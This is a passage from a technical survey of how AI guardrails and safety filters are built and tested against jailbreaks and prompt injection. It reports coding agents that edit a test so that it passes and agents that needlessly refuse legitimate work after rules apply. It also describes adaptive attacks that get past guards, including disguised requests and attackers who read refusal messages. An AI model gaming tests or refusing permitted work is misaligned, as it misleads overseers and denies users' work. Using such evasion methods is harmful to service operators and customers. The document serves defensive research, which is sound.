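Even 68.5% probably overstates performance against real attacks, because the test requests are plain. Slater lists disguised requests, long conversations that lead up to a request, and instructions hidden in a document as untested. Plain requests from one list also tend to share wording. In one case, a text pattern the system wrote for an identity theft request would have caught a request on an unrelated subject, because both asked how to avoid detection.

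When Slater allowed only text patterns, the rules blocked 279 of the 520 requests, compared with 36 when he allowed only similarity filters. In RapidResponseBench, however, text patterns were among the methods whose performance dropped most when the attack technique changed. They probably did well in Slater's test because the later requests were phrased like the earlier ones.

The 0.27% success rate may be too low because the judge that protects the system, GPT-4o, also scores the experiment. If GPT-4o wrongly classifies an answer as safe, the answer goes to the user, and the same mistake can keep it out of the count. Slater checked the judge on 200 harmful requests with simulated answers, and it missed none. By the usual statistical rule of thumb, no misses in 200 cases is compatible with a true miss rate of up to 3 ÷ 200, or 1.5%, which is more than five times the measured success rate.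 Scoring a sample of the delivered answers by hand, or with an unrelated judge, would have given a more reliable figure.

False positives grew with the number of rules. Slater ran the learning loop on four target models and tested each set of rules on 260 harmless requests. The model with the most safety training needed 46 rules, which wrongly blocked 0.4% of the requests. Sets of 62 and 223 rules blocked 1.9% and 2.3%, and the average set of 240 rules for the untrained model blocked 4.4%. The samples are small, and the rules differed in more than their number, but the trend is consistent with each added rule being another chance to block a harmless request.

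### From test rates to live traffic

The frozen rules wrongly blocked six of 260 harmless requests, or 2.31%. Suppose that a service with these rules receives a million requests and that 100 of them are attacks, which makes attacks ten times rarer than at the bank:

| | Blocked | Let through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks | 68 | 32 | 100 |
| Harmless requests | 23,100 | 976,800 | 999,900 |

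The service would block about 340 harmless requests for every attack it stopped. The true ratio could be much lower or higher, because six mistakes in 260 are compatible with a false positive rate between about 1% and 5%, or between 11,000 and 49,000 wrongly blocked requests.

For half of its blocks to be correct, the service would need a false positive rate of about 1 in 15,000. To demonstrate that rate, a developer would have to run roughly 44,000 harmless requests through the filter without a false positive. None of the tests in this section comes close. Dingeto and Leeney recorded no false positives in 110 realistic harmless texts, but they calculated that the true rate could be as high as 2.7%.

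The same arithmetic weakens the argument that learned rules save time and money. Slater's trials contained only attacks, so the rules cut the judge's work by more than half. In the million requests above, they would stop 68 attacks early, and the judge would still have to read about 977,000 requests. Slater concedes that harmless requests always go on to the judge and calls this a serious constraint.

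The rules would be more useful for choosing which requests to examine. If a match sent the request to the judge instead of blocking it, the judge would review about 23,000 requests in a million, and few customers would notice a mistake. But the 32 attacks that match no rule would then bypass the judge.

### Rules for what agents do

Filters on messages can miss an agent's actions, so some researchers generate rules about the actions themselves. *AgentGuard* (Dai and Wang, 2027) does this for coding agents, which change files and run commands in a software project. Dai and Wang started from recorded failures. In a typical failure, the agent is told to fix a bug without touching the tests, but it edits a test so that it passes.

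Dai and Wang split the records by task so that no task appeared on both sides of the split. They derived 15 rules from 461 failures in 282 tasks. Each rule specifies when it applies, what the agent must not do, any exception, a safe alternative and the stage of work it concerns. For the bug, the rule is that the agent must repair the program and leave the test alone unless instructed to change it.

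They then gave 100 other tasks to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running the model Claude Haiku 4.5. Each task contained one planted problem, such as an unsafe request or a missing file, alongside legitimate work. The agent attempted every task three times with the rules and three times without:

| Share of 300 runs | Without rules | With rules |
|---|---|---|
| At least one abnormal action | 69.0% | 26.7% |
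| Correct response to the planted problem | 25.0% | 62.7% |
| All feasible legitimate work done | 49.0% | 42.0% |
| Needless refusal of legitimate work | 0% | 19.3% |
| Success on every count | 21.7% | 35.0% |

The rules clearly also worked on tasks that were not used to write them, but 33 of the 100 tasks produced abnormal actions both with and without the rules. Chance could explain the fall in completed legitimate work, but not the needless refusals. In nearly one run in five, the agent skipped something it could safely have done, often because it stopped working entirely after a rule applied.

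The test has several limitations. Three people reviewed every run, and they knew which runs had the rules because the rules were visible in the records. The new tasks came from the same collection as the old ones, with the same kinds of planted problem, and every run started from the same software project. Every task had planted problems, so the rate of needless refusals in ordinary work is unknown. The rules are also weaker than a guardrail outside the model because they are only instructions in the agent's prompt. The agent may ignore them, and they cannot stop a command.

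*AIR* (Xiao, Sun and Chen, 2026) checks after each step whether the agent has caused an incident, such as copying a sensitive file into an open folder. If so, the agent follows written instructions to contain and repair the damage. It then writes a guardrail rule, for example one that blocks any future plan to copy files from system folders into users' folders.

Xiao and colleagues tested whether such rules prevent repeat incidents by running the same tasks in three rounds while the system added or refined rules. A coding agent caused 54 incidents in 100 tasks in the first round, six in the second and none in the third. An agent doing simulated household chores caused 67, five and two. The coding agent needed only nine rules in the end, so a single rule evidently covered several incidents. The results show that the rules stop known incidents from recurring, but because every round used the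 same tasks, they don't show how well the rules would work on new tasks.

In the main experiments, people wrote the response rules, which define what counts as an incident and how to repair it. Xiao and colleagues then had GPT-5 write the rules from a few examples, and these rules detected between 85% and 96% of incidents, depending on the type of agent. Some were too specific. For example, a rule against putting a metal fork in a microwave misses other dangerous objects. Others were too abstract, such as a rule stating that a microwave may cause a fire, which gives the agent little to check and makes false alarms more likely.

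The abstract rules' false-alarm rate is uncertain. The system raised no false alarms on 50 harmless household tasks and 35 harmless browser tasks, but that test used the rules written by people. The browser agent also completed only eight of its 35 tasks. Xiao and colleagues recommend that a person check and correct model-written rules.

### What a fixed set of attacks can measure

A fixed set of attacks is well suited to comparing filters because every filter is tested on the same attacks. It matters little for this comparison whether those attacks are typical of what the service will face later.

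A catch rate of 90% on held-out attacks predicts a catch rate of about 90% on further attacks produced in the same way, but real attackers have no reason to limit themselves to those methods. Splitting the attacks by date makes the test more realistic, because a filter built from one month's attacks is then tested on the next month's. *JailbreaksOverTime* (2025) provides data for this, with 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless requests from February to December 2023. The data include real changes in technique, although the attackers were reacting to the defences of 2023 and not to the filter under test.

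Any collection of attacks also becomes outdated. Ming and colleagues note that most guardrail benchmarks do not grow as new jailbreaks appear, so a guard can score well and still fail on later threats. *Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources* (2026) proposes a detector that signals when incoming attacks no longer resemble earlier ones, so operators know when to recalibrate.

Finally, most of these tests try each attack against the filter only once. If Slater's frozen rules miss 31.5% of new requests and the misses are independent, a person who sends three different harmful requests has a 68% chance of getting at least one past the rules. An attacker who also adapts to each refusal should do better, but how much better can't be measured with attacks written before the filter existed.

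## Overfitting to the probe set and its remedies

Several filters in the controlled tests stopped nearly every attack from the families used to build them but let many more through when the technique changed. This is overfitting to the probe set, where a filter recognises known attacks by features peculiar to them and so misses related attacks. It happens when a filter memorises the wording of attacks, when it learns to recognise how they are disguised instead of their intent, or when developers keep adjusting it against the same test attacks.

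### Wording, disguise and repeated tuning

A filter that has memorised the wording of known attacks flags harmless text and misses attacks that are worded differently. *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* (2026) describes a search for prompt injections on GitHub. The researchers expanded common injection phrases into a list of 3,721 and searched a month of posts for matches. After they removed the output of AI review tools and text by project owners, 123 candidates remained, of which 116 were false alarms. In 53 cases the phrase was ordinary English, such as "new instructions", and in 29 someone was quoting an attack to report or discuss it. The list also misses injections that use other phrases or other languages.

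Suspicious keywords can even be more common in harmless activity that resembles an attack than in real attacks. *AgentDrift* (2026) collects records of AI agents at work, some of them hijacked by injections. Suspicious keywords appear in 71.0% of the hijacked records and in 97.3% of the harmless records that most resemble attacks.

A filter learns an attack's disguise when the disguise alone separates harmful from harmless training examples, as verse would if all the bank's harmless examples were in prose. *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports a case in which the misleading clue was position. The study examined defences that train the main model to reject injections, which often come after legitimate text in the training data. Given prompts containing two unrelated, harmless exam questions, Llama 3 with a defence called StruQ refused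 6% of the first questions and 90% of the second, compared with 4% of the second without StruQ. This was the study's most extreme result, and StruQ changes the model itself, but guard classifiers learn from similar labelled examples.

Maiorano rewrote the alert rules after a failed test, and the new rules were then tested on the same requests, which made this one round of repeated tuning. An automatic pipeline can run hundreds of such rounds without anyone reading the test attacks, because it can use the scores alone to guide its changes.

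### Familiar and new attacks

Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, ran ten guard models on 1,300 prompts from public collections and 145 new ones. Four of the models show the range of results:

| Guard model | Correct on public prompts | Correct on new prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 91.0% | 33.8% |
| WildGuard 7B | 87.1% | 41.5% |
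| Granite Guardian 3.2 5B | 56.2% | 49.7% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 51.1% | 24.8% |

Overfitting does not explain all of these drops, because 93% of the new prompts (135) were harmful, compared with about 60% of the public ones. A guard that seldom blocks anything will therefore score worse on the new set even if it detects attacks equally well in both. Young's totals imply that Llama Guard 3 blocked about a fifth of the harmful prompts in each set, so nearly all of its drop comes from the different mix. By the same calculation, Qwen3Guard blocked about 91% of the harmful public prompts but only about 30% of the harmful new ones, which the mix cannot explain.

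The new prompts were also harder, since most placed the request in a plausible business or research setting. Young acknowledges that an unfamiliar style could have caused the drop, and that the results do not prove the guards had seen the public prompts in training.

A cleaner comparison keeps the attacks the same and changes only the training data. Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, collected 18 datasets with 105,000 attacks and harmless texts, and trained simple classifiers on a language model's internal signals as it processed them. The AUC, the chance that a random attack scores higher than a random harmless text, was 0.996 when the training and test texts came from the same datasets. It fell to 0.912 when Fomin held out one whole dataset at a time, so the classifier scored the harmless text higher in 88 of 1,000 pairs instead of 4. Across four language models, the drop ranged from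 8.0 to 16.5 percentage points.

One likely reason is that the datasets are easy to tell apart. A separate classifier identified a text's source dataset with 96.6% accuracy. Most of the datasets contain only attacks or only harmless texts, so a classifier can usually label a text correctly just by recognising its source.

*AgentDrift* demonstrated a still simpler shortcut, a lookup table that ignores everything the agent did. For each test record, it returns the most common label among training records from the same simulated environment. It separated hijacked records from the others with 86.1% accuracy, compared with 55.8% for always guessing the more common answer, so a filter could score well on that test without detecting any attacks.

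*Poly-Guard* (2025) reaches a more favourable conclusion about guards after comparing 19 guard models in eight domains. Models that did well in one part of a domain, such as messaging within social media, tended to do well in its other parts, which suggests that they had learned more than narrow categories. But a guard that performs evenly across topics can still miss an attack disguised in a new way.

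### Harmless text that looks like an attack

An overfitted filter can also block ordinary users' harmless text because it contains words common in attacks, a problem researchers call over-defence. Li and Liu (2024), in *InjecGuard*, built a test for over-defence called NotInject. They compared word frequencies in attacks and ordinary requests and selected words much more typical of attacks, such as "ignore". A language model and three people removed unsuitable words, and a language model then wrote harmless sentences using the rest. The test has 339 prompts, divided equally among those with one, two and three of these words.

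Li and Liu also measured how many attacks each filter caught in other collections. InjecGuard, later renamed PIGuard, is their own filter:

| Filter | NotInject prompts wrongly blocked | Attacks caught |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard | 99.1% | 97.1% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 43.4% | 48.6% |
| Lakera Guard | 12.4% | 53.2% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.3% | 28.3% |
| InjecGuard | 12.7% | 77.4% |

Prompt Guard caught almost every attack by blocking almost everything, and Llama Guard 3 avoided false alarms partly by blocking very little.

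To find out whether the trigger words caused the blocks, Li and colleagues removed them from the 113 prompts that contained three of them. ProtectAI's false positive rate fell from 53.9% to 23.8%, and that of Prompt Guard 2, a newer version of Meta's filter, fell from 11.5% to 1.7%. The rate for a filter from the company deepset barely changed, from 87.6% to 86.7%. Trigger words therefore account for more than half of ProtectAI's mistakes on these prompts but almost none of deepset's.

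Newer guards do better on NotInject. According to *Safety Reconstructed* (2026), Llama Guard 4 wrongly blocks 2.7% of the prompts with three trigger words, Qwen3Guard 3.5% and IBM's Granite 10.6%. But these are general safety models, which may raise few false alarms because they are poor at spotting injections. In *PIDS-Bench*, Shire and Kim (2026) tested two such models, and both caught fewer than half of the injections. NotInject has also been public since 2024, so developers have had time to train on similar prompts.

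Shire and Kim tested detectors on a different set of harmless prompts. They took 872 from public collections, choosing ones about security, system prompts and similar subjects, and wrote another 600 to resemble attacks. Their best detector had an F1 score of 98.8% on ordinary held-out examples and wrongly blocked only 1.2% of the harmless examples among them, but it blocked 31.4% of the 872 public prompts. A plain list of suspicious patterns caught only 3.5% of ordinary test attacks and flagged 22.9% of the public and written prompts combined.

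None of the three detectors that Shire and Kim trained could keep an F1 score of at least 95% while blocking no more than 10% of the 872 lookalike prompts, even with a stricter threshold. Many of the mistakes had high attack scores. In one training run, the best detector scored 32% of the lookalikes at 0.9 or above. Shire and Kim chose these prompts to provoke errors, so an error rate of about a third does not predict the rate in live traffic. That traffic also varies by company, and a security company's customers might discuss system prompts much more often than the bank's customers do.

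### Why a reused test set misleads

Suppose a pipeline tests every candidate filter on the same 100 probes, 50 of them attacks and 50 harmless, and every candidate is useless because it decides by tossing a coin. Each candidate gets 50 right on average, but the pipeline keeps the one with the best score:

| Useless filters tried | Expected best score on the 100 probes | Expected score of that filter on 100 new probes |
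|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 50 |
| 10 | 58 | 50 |
| 200 | 64 | 50 |
| 1,000 | 66 | 50 |

With 200 candidates, the chance that at least one gets 60 or more right is 99.7%. A developer who saw the best score rise from 50 to 64 would probably take it for progress.

The results become more misleading if the pipeline uses the scores to build its next filter. Suppose it reverses the decisions of every filter that scored below 50, leaves the others alone, and lets all 200 vote. After the reversals, the filters are right on about 54% of the probes on average, and the majority vote magnifies that small advantage. The combined filter gets about 87 of the 100 probes right, but still only about half of new ones.

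If the candidates are fixed before testing, statistics can allow for their number. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, give the standard bound. For k filters and n probes, the probability that any measured score differs from the true one by more than ε is at most

2k · exp(−2ε²n).

For 200 filters and 100 probes, setting this probability to 5% gives a margin ε of about 21 percentage points, so a score of 64 is no evidence of skill. Reducing the margin to 5 points would require about 1,800 probes. The bound does not cover the voting filter, because the pipeline used the probes to build it.

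Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) explain in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* that a holdout score is trustworthy only while the filter being scored is independent of the holdout set. Every score reveals something about the set, and a developer who acts on it carries that information into the next version of the filter. Their method, Thresholdout, limits what the developer learns. It compares a filter's result on the data used to build it with its result on the holdout set. If the two are close, it reports only that. Otherwise, it returns the holdout result with random noise added.

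Thresholdout can answer a number of questions that grows exponentially with the size of the holdout set, as long as the number of overfitted candidates stays within a limit that grows with the square of that size. *The Generic Holdout* (2018) identifies this limit as a restriction of the method. The limit could matter for a pipeline that generates many overfitted filters.

Blum and Hardt studied the same problem in machine-learning competitions, where entrants repeatedly submit predictions and see their scores. Their method, the Ladder, publishes a new score only if it beats the entrant's previous best by a set margin, and otherwise repeats the old score. This hides most small, lucky gains. If an entrant makes k submissions and the competition scores each on the same n probes, the Ladder's worst-case error is proportional to (log k / n)^(1/3). On an ordinary leaderboard, it grows with the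 square root of k. Because of the cube root, halving the Ladder's bound takes about eight times as many probes.

Reuse doesn't always do this much damage. Blum and Hardt also examined submissions to a real Kaggle competition and found little overfitting, even with the ordinary leaderboard. The guarantees of both methods depend on future cases resembling the holdout set, and an attacker has a strong incentive to make them different.

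### Patches that pass their tests

Automatic program repair tools had the same problem a decade earlier. These tools try changes to a faulty program until it passes a set of tests. In *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems* (2015), Qi, Long and colleagues re-examined the patches from three of them. The best known, GenProg, had reportedly fixed 55 of 105 bugs, but they found correct patches for only two. Errors in the testing scripts had let through many patches that did not pass the tests. Most patches from the three tools simply removed functionality. Qi and colleagues then built a tool that could only delete code, and it produced at least as many correct patches as each of the others. A filter that blocks all verse similarly stops the attack by removing something that customers use.

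Smith, Barr and colleagues measured overfitting in *Is the Cure Worse Than the Disease?*, also from 2015. They had repair tools patch small student programs using one set of tests, then checked the patches with an independent set. The patches seldom raised the share of independent tests that a program passed. If the program already passed most of its tests, a patch was as likely to break one as to fix one. More thorough tests led to better patches. Novice programmers also overfitted, and the tools did no worse, so a hurried manual fix to a guardrail may need the same independent check as a generated one.

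### Remedies and their costs

Two of the usual remedies, harmless twins and generated variants, change the filter itself. The other four make the measurements more honest.

| Remedy | What it is for | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Hold out whole attack families | Shows how the filter handles techniques missing from its training data | An extra filter to build for each family |
| Pair each attack with a harmless twin in the same form | Stops the disguise from giving away the answer | Realistic twins, and sometimes full retraining |
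| Generate variants of each attack | Makes exact wording less useful as a clue | Computing time, wrong labels and artificial style |
| Fix the false positive rate before comparing filters | Stops a filter from winning just by blocking more | A large set of typical harmless messages |
| Keep a private test set | Keeps the score independent of the filter | Attacks that cannot help to build filters |
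| Retire used probes | Limits repeated tuning | A steady supply of new attacks |

Fomin's results are the best evidence for holding out whole groups of attacks, because random splits of the same data hid a gap of 8 percentage points or more. Holding out groups does not close the gap, and the seven standard techniques Fomin tried for helping a classifier cope with unfamiliar data had effects ranging from a loss of 1.75 points to a gain of 0.7. A team with ten attack families in its bank would have to build ten filters for testing and an eleventh for release. Each filter takes minutes to build with a simple classifier, but the process could be too expensive with a fine-tuned guard. The team also has to keep attacks from the same source or simulated environment together, or the filter may recognise the setting rather than the attack.

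The evidence for harmless twins is mixed. When Li and Liu added generated attacks to InjecGuard's training data, the share of attacks it caught rose from 70.2% to 76.0%, but its false positive rate on NotInject rose from 24.8% to 35.7%. To find the words responsible, they ran each entry in the filter's vocabulary through it separately and recorded which ones it flagged as attacks. They then used a language model to write 1,000 harmless sentences containing those words. Retraining from scratch with these sentences cut the false positive rate to 12.7% and raised the share of attacks caught to 77.4%. Further training of the finished filter cut the false positive rate only to 31.9%, which is a drawback for pipelines that rely on quick updates.

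Li and Liu used the same language model and instructions to write these training sentences and the NotInject test, so part of the gain may come from a shared style. Shire and Kim's results make this more likely. Adding 419 purpose-written lookalikes to the training data cut their best detector's false positive rate from 48.1% to 0.1% on the purpose-written test prompts, but only from 31.4% to 31.0% on test prompts from public collections. The number of lookalikes made no consistent difference. Shire and Kim did not try lookalikes drawn from the public collections, which might have worked better. The bank should therefore start from its own customers' messages and rewrite them as verse, much as Sangfor's software applies each attack's rewriting rules to harmless requests.

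Generated variants accounted for most of the fine-tuned guard's success in RapidResponseBench, but their realism matters as well as their number. *Fence* (Lakara, Shi and Silavong, 2026) describes a method from JPMorgan Chase in which one language model writes unsafe messages and a second tries to tell them from real ones. The second model's explanations guide changes to the first model's instructions. A small prompt-injection guard trained on the resulting data averaged an F1 score of 92%, compared with 86% when the first model wrote the data in a single pass.

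The test used 581 real messages that people had labelled, 114 of them unsafe. Real messages mattered because the unsafe training examples were synthetic, while the harmless ones came from real users. The guard could have learned to recognise synthetic text rather than unsafe content, and it would still have scored well on a test built the same way.

Comparing detectors at different false positive rates can be badly misleading. Fomin gave a judge model four differently worded instructions for detecting injections in outside material. Depending on the wording, it caught between 11% and 93% of the attacks, but its false positive rate also rose, from 1.4% to 18.9%. At a false positive rate of 3.5%, the best usable wording caught 46.0% of the attacks and Fomin's classifier caught 68.2%. Developers have to reset the threshold after every update. When Shire and Kim trained the same detector five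 times with different random starting points, the threshold with the best F1 score ranged from 0.01 to 0.904.

The case for private test sets and retired probes rests mainly on the theory of reused holdouts. Kaggle already follows part of this advice by basing final rankings on data that never influenced the public scores. The bank could similarly give its pipeline two-thirds of the red team's new findings and reserve the rest for the release gate. The gate would report only whether a filter passed, because detailed scores and lists of missed attacks would help the pipeline tune the next filter to the test.

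When a reserved attack gets through, the bank will want to fix the weakness at once, but an attack used to build a filter can no longer serve as an independent test of it. The bank can move the attack to the building set and ask the red team for a replacement from a different family. Attacks moved this way still belong in the regression tests.

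## Experiments in which the attacker adapts to the new filter

Even a private test set contains only attacks written before the filter existed. *Recommendations for Evaluating Adversarial Example Defenses* (Carlini, 2018) uses a simple cipher to explain why stopping such attacks proves little. The cipher replaces each letter with the one 13 places later in the alphabet, so anyone can read a message by shifting the letters back 13 places. Changing the shift to 14 defeats that attack but makes the cipher no safer, because the attacker can shift back 14 places instead. The change would still get a perfect score in a test that only replayed old attacks. In an adaptive test, the attacker starts after the defence is complete and can change the attack in response to it.

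Defences that do well in their original tests can fail when attackers adapt to them. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tuned attacks to 12 recent defences for language models and got past most of them more than 90% of the time. Most of these defences had attack success rates near zero in their original tests.

### What an adaptive test must state

An attacker who gets three tries and sees only refusals is much weaker than one who gets thousands and can see the filter's score, yet a test with either counts as adaptive. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a guide by Carlini and others, therefore asks researchers to state the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities, and to attack the complete defence. The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* also advises developers to have outside parties gather or review the evidence.

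For a generated filter, a test needs to specify at least what the attacker sees, how many tries it gets, whether it trains against the current filter, and who judges success. In three experiments from 2026, an attacker and a guard improved in turn. Qi, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *DARWIN*, and Pahwa, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Peer Pressure*, trained classifiers that screen requests. Man, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *FORK*, developed written rules for a guardrail that checks an agent's actions. Their adaptive tests differed on every point:

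| | Qi and colleagues | Man and colleagues | Pahwa and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the attacker sees | The guard's response to each try | Public messages and the visible effects of each action | A score from the guards, during training only |
| Tries per harmful goal | Up to 60 | 5 | 1 |
| Training against the current guard | The attacker's stock of techniques grew alongside the guard | In the training rounds, but a new attacker ran the final test | Yes, in alternating rounds |
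| What counts as success | The guard passes a request that, according to GPT-4o, is still harmful | Software finds the harmful change in the simulated environment | A classifier finds the main model's answer harmful |

### Training a guard against a growing attacker

DARWIN's attacker disguises requests using a pool of techniques that grows from 50 to 200 during training. When the guard blocks an attempt, the attacker adds or switches techniques based on what has worked before. The guard starts as a copy of Qwen3Guard 8B and goes through 20 rounds of training, with 500 examples in each round.

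For an example x with the correct label y ("safe" or "unsafe"), the attacker gets up to 20 tries to produce a disguised version x̃ that the current guard misclassifies. It disguises harmless requests as well, trying to get them blocked. A separate model discards versions whose meaning has changed. Training then adjusts the guard's weights θ to minimise

L(θ) = E[CE(G_θ(x̃), y)] + λ E[CE(G_θ(x), y)].

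Here E is the average over the examples, and CE (cross-entropy) is a penalty that grows as the guard G_θ gives less probability to the correct label. The first term trains the guard on disguised requests, and the second trains it on the same requests in plain form so that it still classifies ordinary requests well. Qi and colleagues weight the two terms equally (λ = 1). In every round, 450 of the 500 examples are harmless.

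The researchers saved the attacker and the guard at seven stages and ran every attacker against every guard. The attacker with 150 techniques succeeded on 84% of harmful requests against the guard from the 50-technique stage, so a company that deployed that guard and stopped updating it would have had little protection against the later attacker. Later guards resisted the earlier attackers better.

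A guard can stop most individual attempts and still fail against a persistent attacker. If the tries were independent and equally likely to succeed, an 84% success rate over 60 tries would mean a chance of only about 3% per try. Real tries are not independent, because the attacker learns from its failures and some requests are easier to disguise than others. The 84% includes requests that got past the guard but that the main model might have refused.

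The guard also improved on unfamiliar attacks. Attacks from families that the researchers had excluded from training succeeded 54% of the time against the guard from the 50-technique stage, but only 26% of the time against the guard from the 200-technique stage. Extra training alone explains little of this, because a guard trained against the same 50 techniques throughout still let 49% through. However, these attacks did not adapt to the guard. The researchers generated them once, from 30 techniques and 100 harmful requests, and used the same set on every guard. The 26% is therefore a held-out result like those in the controlled tests, and an attacker who could respond to the guard would probably do better.

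Qi and colleagues tested a guard that skipped the loop and trained once on a large collection of attacks from the strongest attacker, with the same amount of training data. Across nine public collections of harmful prompts, this guard caught 89.6%, compared with 95.0% for the guard from the full loop. When the finished attacker wrote new attacks against the guard as it trained, the guard caught 92.5%. So about half of the gain came from aiming attacks at the guard's current mistakes, and the rest from letting the attacker develop at the same time. The researchers list only one random seed for training, so chance could account for part of these gaps. *AgentPolicyForge* (2026) describes a similar control for guards on agents, in which the guard keeps training while its archive of attack strategies stays fixed.

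The harmless examples turned out to be essential. The researchers removed first the disguised ones and then all of them, and measured how many harmless requests the guard let through. PIQA consists of everyday questions about physical tasks, and JBB-Benign of harmless requests on sensitive subjects:

| Training data | PIQA questions passed | JBB-Benign requests passed |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 98.8% | 80.0% |
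| Without disguised harmless requests | 81.5% | 59.0% |
| Without any harmless requests | 58.2% | 25.0% |

Without the disguised harmless requests, the guard blocked nearly one in five undisguised everyday questions. Both reduced versions caught more attacks than the complete one, so a developer who compared only the number of attacks caught would have chosen the worst of the three guards.

This is better evidence that harmless twins help than Shire and Kim's experiment, in which purpose-written lookalikes barely helped on prompts from public collections. The results possibly differ because DARWIN's attacker aims its harmless rewrites at the guard's current mistakes. The complete guard still blocked one in five of the harmless requests on sensitive subjects.

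### An attacker who reads the refusals

A guardrail that blocks an agent's action usually returns a message, which an attacker may be able to read. Suppose a customer asks her bank's agent to raise her rent payment to the amount in her landlord's letter, and an attacker has planted a different account number in the letter. If the message says only that the request cannot go ahead, the agent may give up on the rent payment altogether. If it explains what evidence would justify a new payee, the attacker learns what to forge. Man and colleagues worked through a similar case, in which a better message points out that the customer asked to change the amount, not the recipient.

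In FORK, the generated filter is a library of written rules about when to block an action and what to disclose afterwards. A language model revises the rules after each round, while the guard model's weights stay fixed. Training used 65 pairs of tasks. Each pair had a harmful and a harmless goal in the same simulated setting, so the setting could not reveal which goal was harmful. The attacker had five tries at each harmful goal, read every public message and revised its written tactics. The attacker and the filter were each updated four times.

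FORK keeps all earlier versions of both sides, so that a rule against the newest attacker does not reopen an old weakness. Let M_ij be the share of harmful goals that attacker i achieves against guardrail j. To choose opponents for the guardrail, the software looks for the mix of attackers x that solves

max_x min_y xᵀMy,

where y is a mix of guardrails. This is the mix of attackers that does best against whichever guardrails resist it most. It chooses the guardrails that the attacker trains against in the same way, with the roles reversed. When the researchers always used the latest opponent instead, the attack success rate in a later test rose from 31.1% to 36.2%.

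Averaged over all versions of the attacker, the attack success rate fell from 51.0% against the initial guardrail to 36.5% after one update and 32.7% after two. Updates three and four brought no further improvement, and the team deployed the version produced by update two.

The attacker's next update raised its success rate against each revised guardrail, from 35.9% to 37.5% against the first, from 31.2% to 35.9% against the second, and from 37.5% to 39.1% against the third. Each gain amounts to only one to three of the 65 tasks, and these were the tasks used in training.

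For the final test, Man and colleagues used 474 scenarios adapted from published benchmarks and a different language model as the attacker. Averaged over three agents, the attack success rate was 78.4% without a guardrail, 55.0% with the strongest competing guardrail, and 14.1% with FORK's best guard model. The attacker adapted within each attempt but had not trained against the finished guardrail, and the researchers acknowledge that an attacker trained against it might find other failures.

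Little of that large fall seems to come from the learned rules. The researchers took one agent and a cheaper guard model and compared several versions of the guardrail:

| Guardrail | Attacks that succeeded | Legitimate tasks completed under attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 95.0% | 73.8% |
| Initial instructions, fixed refusal message | 30.3% | 58.6% |
| Initial instructions, explanations | 39.3% | 60.1% |
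| Learned rules, explanations | 31.1% | 68.4% |

Most of the protection came from the researchers' handwritten initial instructions, which told the guard model to accept only the operator's settings and the customer's authenticated request as authority for an action. Adding explanations then helped the attacker more than the customer, and the learned rules removed most of that added risk. In this comparison, the rounds of attack and repair made the guardrail more useful but no safer than a fixed refusal. The learned rules come from a single training run, so the difference between 30.3% and 31.1% means little.

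The same experiment shows how much fixed attacks can understate an agent's vulnerability. Without a guardrail, only 0.1% and 0.2% of the fixed injections in the AgentDojo benchmark succeeded against two of the three agents. The adaptive attacker's success rates against those two agents were 66.3% and 73.9%. Not all of this difference comes from adaptation, because the adaptive attacker could also alter the user's message and had five attempts instead of one.

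### Populations of attackers and guards

Pahwa and colleagues, at Amazon, mainly study attackers who hide weaknesses in program code, but they also applied their method to jailbreaks. Four attackers rewrite harmful requests, and four guards decide which prompts to block. The two sides train in alternating blocks over 1,000 rounds. Every 50 rounds, a variant of the stronger members replaces the weakest one. The attacker's reward for a prompt p is

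R(p) = H(p) × (1 − q(p)).

H(p) is 1 if the prompt stays on topic and draws a harmful answer from the main model, and 0 otherwise. q(p) is essentially the guards' average confidence that they should block the prompt. The attacker gains nothing from a prompt that passes the guards but has lost its harmful purpose.

In the paper's headline jailbreak test, its guard cut the attack success rate from 36.0% to 4.6%, while WildGuard, an existing guard of the same size, cut it to 8.9%. No attacker adapted to the guard in this test, which used the 1,725 prompts of a public collection unchanged. About half of those prompts are harmless, which lowers every rate. On the harmful prompts alone, the paper's guard cut the rate from 72.0% to 9.2%.

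The adaptive results come from a separate test, in which the fully trained attacker faced several guards:

| Guard | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Guard after 25% of its training | 38.2% |
| Guard after 50% of its training | 31.5% |
| WildGuard, which took no part in training | 27.8% |
| Guard trained against an attacker that never changed | 18.6% |
| Fully trained guard | 9.3% |

The gap between 18.6% and 9.3% is the most direct evidence from these experiments that training against an adaptive attacker improves a guard. Part of the gap may arise because the fully trained guard had already trained against earlier versions of the same attacker. The attacker also stopped training when the guard did, whereas anyone attacking a deployed guard could keep practising against it until the next update.

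The three systems can't be ranked by their percentages because each percentage measures something different. The 84% for DARWIN's early guard is the chance that at least one of 60 tries gets past the guard. FORK's 14.1% is the chance that an attacker causes real damage in a simulated environment within five attempts, and the 9.3% here is the share of single prompts that draw a harmful answer.

Pahwa and colleagues similarly warn against directly comparing their results with those of MAGIC, another system that trains an attacker and a defender together. MAGIC's published attack success rate fell from 36.5% to 2.3%, and theirs fell from 36.0% to 4.6%. But MAGIC retrains the main model instead of adding a guard, and its developers counted only harmful prompts and used a different judge. Carlini argues more generally that a score on fixed attacks can't show whether a defence is better than one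 that faced adaptive attacks.

### Whether the rounds converge

The rounds might converge to a point where neither the attacker nor the guard could gain by changing. They might instead cycle, with the guard losing its ability to block old attacks as it learns to block new ones, and the attacker could then reuse the old ones. The attacker might also keep succeeding but need more time and more attempts.

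Updating the attacker and the filter in turn does not guarantee convergence. *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games* (2022) analyses a simple game between a classifier and an attacker who alters its inputs. If each side always makes the best reply to the other's last move, the two may keep changing strategies indefinitely, even though the game has a stable solution in which the classifier is robust. Guards for language models learn more gradually and often retain old examples, so they need not behave this way.

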